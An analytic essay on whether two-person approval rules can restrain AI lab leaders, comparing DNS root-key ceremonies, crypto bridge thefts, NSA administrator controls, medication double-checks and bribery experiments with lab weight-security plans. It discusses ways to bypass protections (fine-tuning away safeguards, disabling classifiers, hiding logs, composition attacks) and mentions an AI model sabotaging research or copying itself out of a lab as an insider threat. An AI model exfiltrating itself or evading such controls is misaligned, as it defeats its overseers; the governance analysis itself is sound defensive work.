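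### Cameras, scripts and witnesses

Before each ceremony, IANA publishes a script of every step. External witnesses follow it in the room, and staff document any departure from it. Anyone may watch the live broadcast, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites a small number of observers to attend in person. The ceremonies are slow; one in May 2022 involved 14 people and took six hours, according to Ondřej Filip, one of the Culpeper officers.

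After a ceremony, IANA publishes enough material for an outsider to check what happened. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the record of the 12 November ceremony at Culpeper, includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, activity logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. An outside firm also audits the process.

The filming is mainly meant to expose misuse. In the talk *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Kim Davies, who heads IANA, explains that the greatest danger is undetected use of the key, because ICANN can replace the key if it knows of unauthorised access. Replacement is ordinarily slow. A timeline from NOG.fi, a group of Finnish network operators, shows that ICANN generated the latest key in 2024 and scheduled its first use for 11 October 2026. But an AI lab cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights at all, so its ceremony would need to prevent misuse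 as well as reveal it.

The representatives have better information than a missile crew because they know in advance what the key is supposed to sign and can compare each step with the script. Their decision is also much easier, since signing the next quarter's keys is routine and everyone present wants it done. A long series of uneventful ceremonies is therefore weak evidence of how the representatives would respond to an improper request from ICANN.

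### The ceremony without the representatives

ICANN could bypass its own officers well before the pandemic. Staff had drilled open the deposit boxes of two representatives who had resigned, and ICANN had designed both sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone. In February 2020, the lock on a safe failed the day before a ceremony, and drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. Davies acknowledges that nobody had properly defined the conditions for a staff-only ceremony.

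The next ceremony was due at Culpeper on 23 April, when few of the officers could travel. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), from a special board meeting a week earlier, rank four options:

- hold the ceremony as planned
- find another date for the three officers who lived in the United States, with nobody in reserve
- use only staff from the Los Angeles area
- stop signing the root zone altogether

ICANN expected the last option to carry a high risk of widespread outages. Missing the ceremony would have been no better, because signature checks would have begun to fail in July. All the board members present voted to authorise the plans, and ICANN held the ceremony at El Segundo with only staff on site.

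Four of the seven officers had already agreed to send their credentials to Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each officer's credentials went to a different ICANN employee. An officer's credential is one of two keys to a deposit box, so ICANN's staff now had both keys to four boxes, one more than they needed to activate the hardware. Seven employees of ICANN or PTI carried out the ceremony. The officers followed on a private video call and could interrupt, while the public watched the broadcast.

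The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three, and ICANN kept the later signatures until they were due. This was a sensible precaution when nobody knew how long the travel restrictions would last, but it also removed two later ceremonies at which the officers could have withheld consent.

When Davies posted the plan in March, Myasoedov (2020) warned on the same mailing list that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies replied that he hoped confidence did not depend on the representatives alone, since ICANN also had audits, broadcasts and published records. Those measures are well suited to detecting misuse but poorly suited to stopping ICANN from using the key without outside consent, because they only reveal what staff do.

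The officers agreed to send their keys, but a refusal might not have stopped the ceremony, because Davies's plan named drilling the boxes as the alternative. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to ask officers to send their keys, or to drill the boxes on camera, if the officers are unavailable and there is no time to reschedule. If neither site is accessible, staff may generate a temporary key elsewhere. The procedure does not define "unavailable", so it is unclear whether an officer who refuses to come would count.

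ICANN also controlled the rules for the ceremonies. An internal committee revised them on 6 April, ten days before the board voted, and did not need to hold a formal public consultation. Staff did consult the representatives, the auditor and several technical groups, and Davies reported broad support among those directly involved.

ICANN acted openly and had a strong reason. It also depended on outside trust, because its signatures would be useless if network operators stopped relying on them. Yet within about two months of recognising the problem, it had moved from sharing control with outsiders to holding enough keys itself, though the hardware still required three cards. According to the NOG.fi timeline, in-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022, so an emergency measure can last a long time even when nobody is trying to prolong it.

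ICANN needed an override because the signatures expire on a fixed date, whereas a lab can usually postpone a training run.

### Ronin and Multichain

Ronin was a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge let players move cryptocurrency between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain, so it held a great deal of their money. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, computers that each had a signing key.

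The rule required signatures from five of nine validators, but Sky Mavis, the company that created the game and the blockchain, ran four of them. Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran another. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that Axie DAO had put Sky Mavis on an approved list for that validator in November 2021, when the two were working together. They stopped working together the following month, but nobody withdrew the permission. Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five signatures.

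In March 2022 an attacker gained control of those five validators, and no other validator had to approve the transfers that followed. Ronin's *Community Alert* puts the loss at 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. The theft took place on 23 March, and Ronin discovered it six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal. Evidently nobody was watching the bridge closely enough to notice sooner.

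Sky Mavis responded by saying it would raise the threshold for withdrawals to eight of the nine validators and add more validators, according to Fortune (2022). With four validators still under its control, the company would need four outside signatures, which is a large improvement if separate organisations run the other five. The higher threshold also makes the bridge easier to block, because two refusals or breakdowns would now stop every withdrawal, whereas it previously took five. Sky Mavis could have reduced its own power without raising the threshold by handing over some of its validators.

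At Multichain, another bridge, each server held a share of a key, and the servers computed signatures jointly, so no machine ever had to assemble the whole key. Different operators supposedly ran the servers. But in a July 2023 statement, Multichain's team said that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive in May and that the operators had since found their access to the servers revoked. The servers had reportedly been running under his personal cloud account.

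More than $100 million left the bridge that July in transfers the team called abnormal, and Multichain closed soon afterwards. It is still unclear who moved the money. If the reports about the account are right, the operators had never had secure control of their shares, because one person could shut them out. Dividing the key should also have let the service survive the loss of any one participant, but the team could not run it without the chief executive.

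### Counting holders instead of keys

Cryptography can enforce how many keys an action requires, but not how many independent people or organisations hold them. Ronin's bridge could verify that five valid keys had signed a withdrawal, but it had no way to check whether five organisations had agreed to it.

A better measure of divided control is the smallest number of separate holders who could together meet the threshold k. Counting holders from the one with the most keys downward, until their combined keys reach k, gives this number. A holder is whoever can use a key, regardless of whose name is attached to it.

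| Arrangement | Threshold | Fewest organisations that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, ordinary ceremony | 3 of 7 cards | 4: three officers' organisations and ICANN, unless ICANN drills the boxes |
| Root key, April 2020 | 3 of 7 cards | 1: ICANN |
| Ronin, without the Axie DAO permission | 5 of 9 signatures | 2 |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 signatures | 1: Sky Mavis |
| Ronin, under the promised 8-of-9 rule | 8 of 9 signatures | 5, if the other validators are all separate |
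| Multichain, 2023 | A set number of servers | Reportedly 1: the chief executive |

To count the holders correctly, someone has to investigate who owns the servers, who administers the accounts, and which permissions are still active. The count can change while the threshold stays the same, as it did when Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis access. IANA makes some of these checks for the root key. It publishes the representatives' names, bars people affiliated with the operator, repeats background checks every five years, and makes recovery holders prove each year that they still have their shares. But IANA runs these checks itself, so they are more useful against a careless or dishonest representative than against the operator.

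The count also depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. The four ICANN employees who received keys in April 2020 were separate holders against a lone thief, but much less so against an improper request from ICANN's executives, who had authority over all four. IANA's policy gives such employees some ground for refusing, since deliberate violations can lead to dismissal, but their own management would have to enforce it. If a lab split a key among its own staff, giving one share to an outsider would add a second party only if the lab could not reach the threshold without that share.

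## How second approvers behave: NSA administrators, nurses and bribery experiments

A rule can require a second person's consent, but it can't ensure that this person will examine the request or be willing to refuse it. Evidence from computer administrators at the NSA, nurses giving medicines, and students in bribery experiments suggests that a second approver often catches less than the rule's designers expected. Two people who both gain from a dishonest decision can behave worse than one person deciding alone.

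### Pairing administrators at the NSA

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about its surveillance programmes. System administrators maintain computers and can often reach files they don't need to read. That June, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access. Most of them were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013) reports that Alexander was considering employing fewer administrators and requiring staff to pair up before opening classified documents.

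By July Alexander had announced a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. He warned that the change would take time because the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called the measure effective but expensive. He compared it to the US Navy's two-person control of encryption keys, introduced after warrant officer John Walker sold keys to the Soviet Union. Some commenters on the post were less confident, pointing out that moving a key is a brief task with a fixed procedure, whereas administrators spend hours fixing unexpected problems. Over that time a partner may stop watching, or come to trust the person at the keyboard.

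The NSA began 40 security measures after the leak and told the congressional intelligence committees in June 2015 that 34 were complete. Congress had the Department of Defense Inspector General check the results, and *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures at four sites. The agency had fully implemented two, partly implemented another two, and failed to implement three effectively.

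Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the partial successes. The sites followed a consistent process for authorising entry. But at three of the four sites, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. When racks are unlocked, either person can touch the equipment inside, so each has to watch the other the whole time.

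The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, the extra powers that administrators have. It could not document how many there had been before the leak, because it had relied on a spreadsheet it no longer had. It made some users reapply for access, used that process to set a starting figure, and reported the result as a reduction. The number then rose steadily. Alexander had meanwhile announced a plan to replace about 90% of the system administrators with automation, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*.

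The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and that its progress was "a good news story". The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the agency had been under pressure but stood by the finding that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly complete. A lab that reports on its own approval rule would have the same temptation to overstate its progress, and without an outside audit the overstatement might go unnoticed.

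The public version of the audit is heavily redacted, and the auditors did not choose the four sites at random. It does not report how often people entered alone or how many requests a second administrator stopped. It is therefore better evidence of how an organisation sets up a two-person rule than of how the second person behaves.

The two-person rule may also have weakened a check on the NSA's leaders. Snowden acted alone to expose programmes he thought were wrong, and a two-person rule makes both ordinary theft and that kind of disclosure harder. A lab that required two people to open internal documents would also make it harder for one employee to leak evidence of misconduct.

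### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. The check is independent if the second nurse compares the drug, dose and patient with the written order without help from the first. It is primed if the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as the name of the drug. A primed nurse is more likely to see what the first nurse described, even if the description is wrong.

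*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, none of which measured harm to patients, and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. It rated only three of the studies as good. One followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. Another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. In the studies that reported compliance by dose, nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the required checks.

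In the good study without a significant result, researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double check, or the sedative midazolam, which did not. They planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose in each case. All of the double-checking group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%.

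These differences are large, but there were so few pairs that the difference for the dose could be due to chance, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway. Two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose. Koyama and colleagues note that independent checks in the simulation caught both kinds of error more often than primed checks did. In some pairs, one nurse raised a concern and the other wrongly reassured them.

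In 2016, observers in a much larger study watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then looked for errors, counting any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these in some way, but did so independently for only 36, or 1%.

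There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double check and 71 per 100 without one. Double checking showed no significant benefit after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions. The hospital had explained in detail, with a flow chart, that the second nurse must work independently. Nurses double-checked in almost every case but left out the independent work that was supposed to make the check effective.

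For another 1,577 doses the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. These doses had 29 errors per 100 with a double check and 37 per 100 without, a difference that remained significant after adjustment. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so one explanation is that people check more carefully when they are unsure. But because nurses chose which doses to check, those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

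Nurses had practical reasons for not checking properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that proper checks were less likely when nurses were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, had no second nurse available or believed the drug was low-risk. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation in children's units, describes the second checks as "largely performative" and cites lack of time as a reason. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital.

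The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* agrees that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. This is reasonable, because most of the evidence concerns checks that were primed or poorly described. Researchers have therefore hardly tested independent checks on real wards. The Sydney study had only 36 examples, too few to evaluate them.

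An approver at a lab who starts with the requester's summary of a training run is making a primed check. The check would be closer to independent if the approver read the test results and wrote down a judgment before seeing the summary. That would take far longer than six minutes, so a lab could do it for only a small number of decisions.

### Why a third approver adds little

Priming is one cause of correlated failure, and a simple model can estimate how much such shared causes reduce the value of extra approvers. Suppose each approver wrongly consents with probability p, and a share c of those errors has a cause that affects everyone, such as a misleading summary. The remaining errors are unrelated. If all n approvers must agree, the probability that they all wrongly consent is approximately

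cp + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The first term covers the errors they make together, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide.

If each approver wrongly consents 10% of the time and their errors have no shared cause, two approvers will both wrongly consent 1% of the time. If 30% of the errors have a shared cause, that rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.07)², or about 3.5%. Adding a third approver lowers it only to about 3.0%.

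| Approvers who must all agree | No shared causes | 15% of errors shared | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

If 30% of errors are shared, adding approvers cannot bring the rate below 3%. Halving the shared portion lowers the rate to 2.2% with only two approvers. A lab with two approvers would therefore gain more by giving them separate sources of information than by adding a third who reads the same summary.

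Adding an approver can make wrong approvals more likely if the required number of approvals stays the same. Suppose a lab requires both of its two approvers to agree, then adds a third but still requires only two approvals. If each approver wrongly consents 10% of the time, the chance that at least two do so rises from 1% to 2.8%, even if their errors are unrelated.

These percentages are illustrative, and a lab would not know its own figures. The model assumes that adding approvers does not make each one less careful, but people may take less care when they share responsibility, as Sagan argued about nuclear guards. It also ignores wrongful refusals, which become more common with more approvers. If two approvers each wrongly refuse 10% of sound requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 19%.

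The model also gives every request the same chance of a shared error, which is a more serious problem for a rule meant to restrain leadership. A chief executive can choose when to ask, what to disclose and how hard to press, so shared causes might account for few errors in routine requests but nearly all of them in the one that matters most. An average from routine requests would not show this.

### When both approvers gain from saying yes

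The model also assumes that approvers decide separately. In practice they may talk, and one person's consent can make it easier for the other to consent. Experiments on the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision, have examined this for corrupt decisions.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the principle because organisations often recommend it against corruption without evidence that it works. Participants played a bribery game with the same partners for ten rounds. Each round had three steps:

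1. A client offered an official a bribe of between 0 and 12 units, and the experimenter tripled it.
2. The official accepted or rejected the bribe. Rejecting it ended the round and gave most of the money to the public.
3. An official who accepted could do the client a favour, which gave the client 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The official could also keep the bribe and do nothing in return.

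The public's gains and losses went to other participants or changed a donation to Doctors Without Borders, so a corrupt deal harmed real people. In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, the choice less favourable to corruption prevailed, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

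In one version, each of the two officials received as much as a single official would have, so any difference would come from deciding together. If they had decided independently, the veto could only have reduced corruption. For example, if each official went along with a deal half the time, both would do so only a quarter of the time. Instead, successful corrupt deals became more common. In the messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the people harmed. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out that returning favours would be profitable.

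An official who kept the bribe and refused the favour prevented the corrupt deal out of greed rather than honesty. Some of the increase in corrupt deals may therefore reflect pairs who had learned to keep a profitable bargain, whereas lone officials were more likely to cheat the client. The veto still failed to protect the public, because both officials wanted the deal.

Other experiments have had different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. It made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Companies also apply the principle to this side of a bribe, and Siemens emphasised it in its internal guidelines after a bribery scandal. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper by Horten (2018), found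 no significant effect from letting two bribe-takers communicate, which is weak evidence against the idea that conversation caused the increase in Schikora's game. The experiments are too few and too different to establish that the four-eyes principle usually increases corruption, but they give little reason to assume that a second signature reduces it.

A second approver can also encourage dishonesty without a bribe. *Corrupt Collaboration* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes an experiment in which one student rolled a die and reported the number to a second student, who then rolled and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each student earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Nobody else could see a student's roll, so either student could lie safely.

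Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5%. Another 36 students who made both rolls alone reported matches in 54.9%, so people lied often by themselves but more with a partner. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, including all five whose partner had reported a six every time and five of the other 15. Obvious lying by the first player seems to have encouraged the second to lie too.

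Pairs lied less when one player's pay was fixed. When the second player received one euro regardless of the result, pairs reported an average of 8.3 matches in 20 rounds, down from 16.3. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player decided whether the numbers matched. Some second players still lied when only their partner could profit.

Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom with similar results. Doubling the payments did not change the amount of lying. Adding two pounds to every payment, so that players earned something even without a match, may have reduced lying, but the evidence was weaker. Each condition in both countries had only 20 pairs, and the same researchers ran both experiments. Only the researchers lost money from the lies, which probably made lying easier.

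The die-rolling pairs did worse than people who acted alone, so a rule that adds a second approver with the same financial interest could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The correlated-failure model leaves out this possibility. In that model, two approvers can never be worse than one, because the joint failure rate is only 10% even if they share all their errors.

People behave better when they expect to be exposed. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries, in which bribery fell substantially when a monitor could detect, report and penalise it. This experiment and Schikora's differ too much to compare the size of their effects, but the monitor could act against the people making the deal, whereas Schikora's second official could only refuse to join it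 and would lose money by refusing. Approvers at a lab might be more useful if they could report an improper request to someone outside the company as well as refuse it.

### From nurses and students to senior engineers

These studies are most informative about mistakes, and none tested whether an approver would refuse a chief executive. Engineers who approve a few training runs a year may pay closer attention than nurses, because they would have less reason to treat the check as routine and could have days to complete it. But they may also find it harder to form an independent judgment, because a nurse can compare the drug with a written order and no equivalent document establishes that a training run is safe.

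Deference is likely to be stronger at a lab. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work even though that colleague usually cannot dismiss them, whereas a chief executive can dismiss an engineer. But a senior engineer may have savings and offers from other companies, which make it easier to refuse. How much approvers deferred would depend partly on whom the leaders chose.

The students were anonymous and had only small sums at stake. An engineer who signs an approval leaves a record that could later damage their career or matter in court, which should discourage obvious collusion. But engineers know each other and may own shares that gain value if a model succeeds, so their situation resembles the die-rolling condition in which both players profited together. Paying one approver a fixed fee might help, though the effect would probably be smaller than in the dice game.

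The students who misreported their dice rolls also knew they were lying. An engineer asked to approve a risky training run may sincerely believe that the run is justified, or that a competitor will go ahead anyway. That belief makes approving easier, because it does not feel dishonest.

A lab could get more relevant evidence by planting flawed requests, as the researchers did with the wrong drug and dose, and counting how many its approvers caught. Some of the requests would have to come from the chief executive, who would need to agree to the test. Even then, approvers who suspected a test could refuse without fearing for their jobs, so a good result would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a real request.

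## Two-person access to model weights at AI labs

Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has required a second person to approve any employee's access to its model weights. A draft standard from 2026 would add stricter vetting and require at least two people in the rooms that house the weights. Both rules mainly guard against theft. They would hinder a hacker or a dishonest engineer, but the approvers work for the lab, and its leaders could misuse a model without copying the weights.

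### How the rule reached AI labs

AI labs and their advisers have several names for the two-person rule, including dual control, two-party control and dual authorization. One early use of "dual control" was in a survey from April and May 2023, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts, mostly from labs, universities and nonprofits, about 50 proposed practices, and 51 of the experts replied. Under the dual control item, at least two people would make critical decisions about developing and deploying models, such as changing the training data.

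Of the 38 people who answered the dual control item, 84.2% agreed, including 52.6% who agreed strongly, and one person disagreed. Average agreement across all 50 practices was similar, at 85.2%. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. Someone could support dual control without considering whether one of the two people might be the other's boss. One respondent suggested adding controls to prevent any single person or group from deploying an advanced system after governance checks have found that doing so could be harmful or illegal, which would apply more directly to leaders.

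In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI. It wanted the rule to cover every system that labs use to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that small labs could do the same. It also suggested that governments might eventually require such security measures through procurement or regulation. Anthropic was still putting the rule into practice itself at the time.

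The research organisation RAND (2024) then included the rule in a wider security plan. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. Multi-party authorization appears at level 3, which should stop most criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority ones. RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5.

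Some of the experts insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing this conflict with software that lets many researchers use the weights but makes copying them difficult, so that very few people could take them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model Claude Opus 4, describes the company's own working system. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against theft and misuse, and is separate from RAND's level 3. The two-person rule was one of more than 100 new security controls.

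### One request for access

Suppose an engineer needs to examine a weights file that seems to be damaged. Under the system Anthropic describes, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer starts with no access, because nobody has permanent access to the critical systems.
2. The engineer confirms their identity with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request when it is made.
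4. If the second person approves, the engineer gets access for a limited period, after which it ends automatically.
5. The system logs the access, and security staff can look for anything unusual.

The time limit makes accounts much less useful to an attacker. Suppose 100 engineers each need the weights for two hours a month. If their access were permanent, an attacker could use any of the 100 accounts at any time. If it expires, the accounts are open for a combined 200 hours a month. A month has about 730 hours, so on average only 0.27 accounts are open at any moment. Security staff also have far less activity to watch. But a time limit does nothing about copies of the weights made while access is open.

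Because a second person must approve access, a thief who steals one engineer's password and security key still can't open the weights. Anthropic gives this as a main benefit of the rule. The approver may only need to ask the engineer in person whether the request is real.

Judging the reason for a request is harder. The requester writes the reason, so the approver makes what the hospital studies call a primed check. The requester may also be an employee who believes a false story. RAND notes that spies rarely need to tell an employee whom they work for or what they want. They can invent a purpose that appeals to the employee's beliefs, such as making a secretive company more transparent. An approver who trusts the employee might then believe the spy's story too.

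Logging requests is useful only if nobody can secretly change the log. Even at level 2, RAND recommends a log that people can add to but not edit. The log could also expose a leader's improper request, but only if someone outside that leader's control reads it.

The rule covers "any employee", which as worded includes the chief executive. But if any authorised colleague can approve a request, the chief executive could keep asking until one agreed. With 30 authorised people, including the requester, a request would be blocked only if all 29 others refused.

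### The SL5 version

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, wants American labs to have the option of level 5 security. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices fall short of that level, and labs will probably not reach it by default before AI can automate much of their research. The group is therefore preparing measures that take years to implement, such as special buildings and chips.

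*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft that builds on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, which includes dual authorization. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The lab decides which commands need two approvals, but the draft emphasizes those that affect "covered models" or the cryptographic keys that protect them. A model is covered if its capabilities pass a threshold the lab sets, so the lab also decides which models the rule protects.

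For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five vetting levels. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and interviewers then question them and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 13 months, intensively monitors custodians' use of its most restricted systems, and limits what they may do after leaving. Even so, the drafters doubt that private vetting is good enough against the best state spies, which is one reason they want two approvers.

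A lab could enforce the rule in either of two ways:

- **Split knowledge.** Each person holds part of a secret, as in Shamir's method, and the command needs all the parts.
- **An approval workflow.** Software records both approvals and then runs the command.

An administrator may be able to change a workflow so that one approval is enough, but can't supply a missing part of a split secret.

The physical rules are stricter. Equipment that can reach protected information must stay inside a Red Zone, a hardened area with shielded walls and interlocking entrance doors. Two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must escort all non-custodians, including staff at the second-highest vetting level, and the lab logs what visitors do.

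The custodian requirement gives no individual custodian a veto. Suppose a lab has 10 custodians and 40 other authorised people, and the requester counts as one of the two approvers. A requester who isn't a custodian would need approval from any one of the 10 custodians, so the request would be blocked only if all 10 refused. A custodian making the same request could get the second approval from any of the other 49 people.

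NIST suggests rotating approval duties so that two people have less chance to collude. This is a sensible defense against theft, because a dishonest engineer can't rely on a friend being on duty. But if a leader controls the rota, rotation also makes it easier for that leader to wait for a compliant approver or schedule one.

### A loaded model is already usable

A split key protects weights only while they are stored. Once a computer has decrypted them and loaded them into its AI chips' memory, people can use the model without a key, and a popular model runs on many machines day and night.

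A two-person rule therefore has to cover more than the stored file:

| Action | Would a split storage key prevent it? | What the two people would also need to control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a stored copy | Yes, without enough shares | Nothing more, if every stored copy has this protection |
| Loading the model on another machine | Only if each load needs the shares again | Which machines may receive the key |
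| Copying weights from a running machine | No | Administrator access and outgoing data |
| Fine-tuning a loaded model | No | The training job and its data |
| Using a loaded model without safeguards | No | The settings that turn off filters and monitoring |

The SL5 draft covers many of these actions by putting the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated computer systems inside the Red Zones. Training, fine-tuning and running a covered model all take place there. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively inside it. AI systems can run experiments without a full human review of their code, but only outside the enclaves.

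Before a chip receives the key to the weights, it can prove cryptographically which machine it is and what software it is running. A lab could use this to release the key only for a program that two people had approved. Signing the code would then matter as much as unlocking the weights. The two people would be approving a particular use of the model, which gives them much more to judge than a request for "access".

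This depends on chips that keep weights secret from the rest of the computer. In the SL5 design, weights arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip encrypts them again before anything leaves. Commercial chips don't yet meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note, for example, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on a separate processor for this protection. They also describe composition attacks, which combine several permitted operations to extract data. If a different pair of people approved each operation, each request might look harmless to the pair approving it, and the theft might go unnoticed.

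Limits on outgoing data provide a second barrier, because frontier models are very large. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days. Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits of this kind by May 2025 and expected to tighten them. The SL5 draft would set a physical limit at the edge of each enclave and require encrypted storage devices for larger transfers. Someone would have to carry the device out of an area where at least one other authorised person was present.

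Fine-tuning is dangerous even if the weights never leave the lab. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that further training could probably easily bypass or remove a model's safeguards. An engineer might have a good reason to fine-tune a model, so an approver would have to examine the training data as well as the stated purpose.

Turning off safeguards may be even easier. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to block requests and answers that could help someone make biological weapons. It can exempt vetted customers from some of this blocking. An employee who could grant the same exemption to an internal account would get a less restricted model without needing access to the weights.

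The largest gap in restraining leadership is that a rule for opening the weights doesn't apply to people who use the model through an internal account, however independent the rule's approvers are. Forethought worries that a small group could secretly use a lab's strongest model. The group could do this without stealing the model, by using an ordinary internal account with the safeguards turned off and the logs hidden.

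### Which attackers the rules cover

The three security plans differ most on employees who already have some access:

| Threat | RAND, level 3 | Anthropic, ASL-3 in May 2025 | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers | Included | Included | Included |
| Employees who cannot request access | Included | Included | Included |
| Employees who can request access | Included | Excluded | Included |
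| Top-priority state operations | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| The lab's leaders acting for themselves | Not named | Excluded if they can request access | Not named |

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones. The labels refer to access rather than skill, so a sophisticated insider is anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This exclusion is surprising because the two-person rule governs access requests from these same people.

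The two-person rule would still hinder a dishonest engineer, who would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic did not promise that it could stop one. It did commit to improving these protections as it prepared for higher security levels. These priorities are reasonable for preventing theft, but they mean that meeting the ASL-3 standard is not evidence that the rule would restrain a chief executive.

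The SL5 draft assumes far stronger opponents, including an operation comparable to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, although the first version has no measures specifically for that threat. Its main intended user is a lab close to fully automating its research, which might have very few people left to serve as approvers.

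RAND comes closest to considering the threat from a lab's own leaders. Its list of attacks includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's executives knowingly help an outsider, perhaps for money. RAND also warns that an investor could gain enough financial or legal leverage over a lab to force it to give access. At level 4, it recommends vetting investors and giving the security team the power to resist pressure from others in the organisation. That power could help an approver refuse a leader's request, if the leader couldn't replace the security team.

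In both of RAND's examples, an outsider is behind the attack. But a founder who wants the model for his own purposes can act without an outside accomplice and without being deceived by a spy.

### The cloud companies' executives

Anthropic also runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which led to a public dispute over who counts as an insider. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded insiders. Critics argued that the promise should cover teams at the cloud companies, whose executives could order staff to extract the weights from machines in their own buildings. They took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so in their view the exclusion did not apply to these executives.

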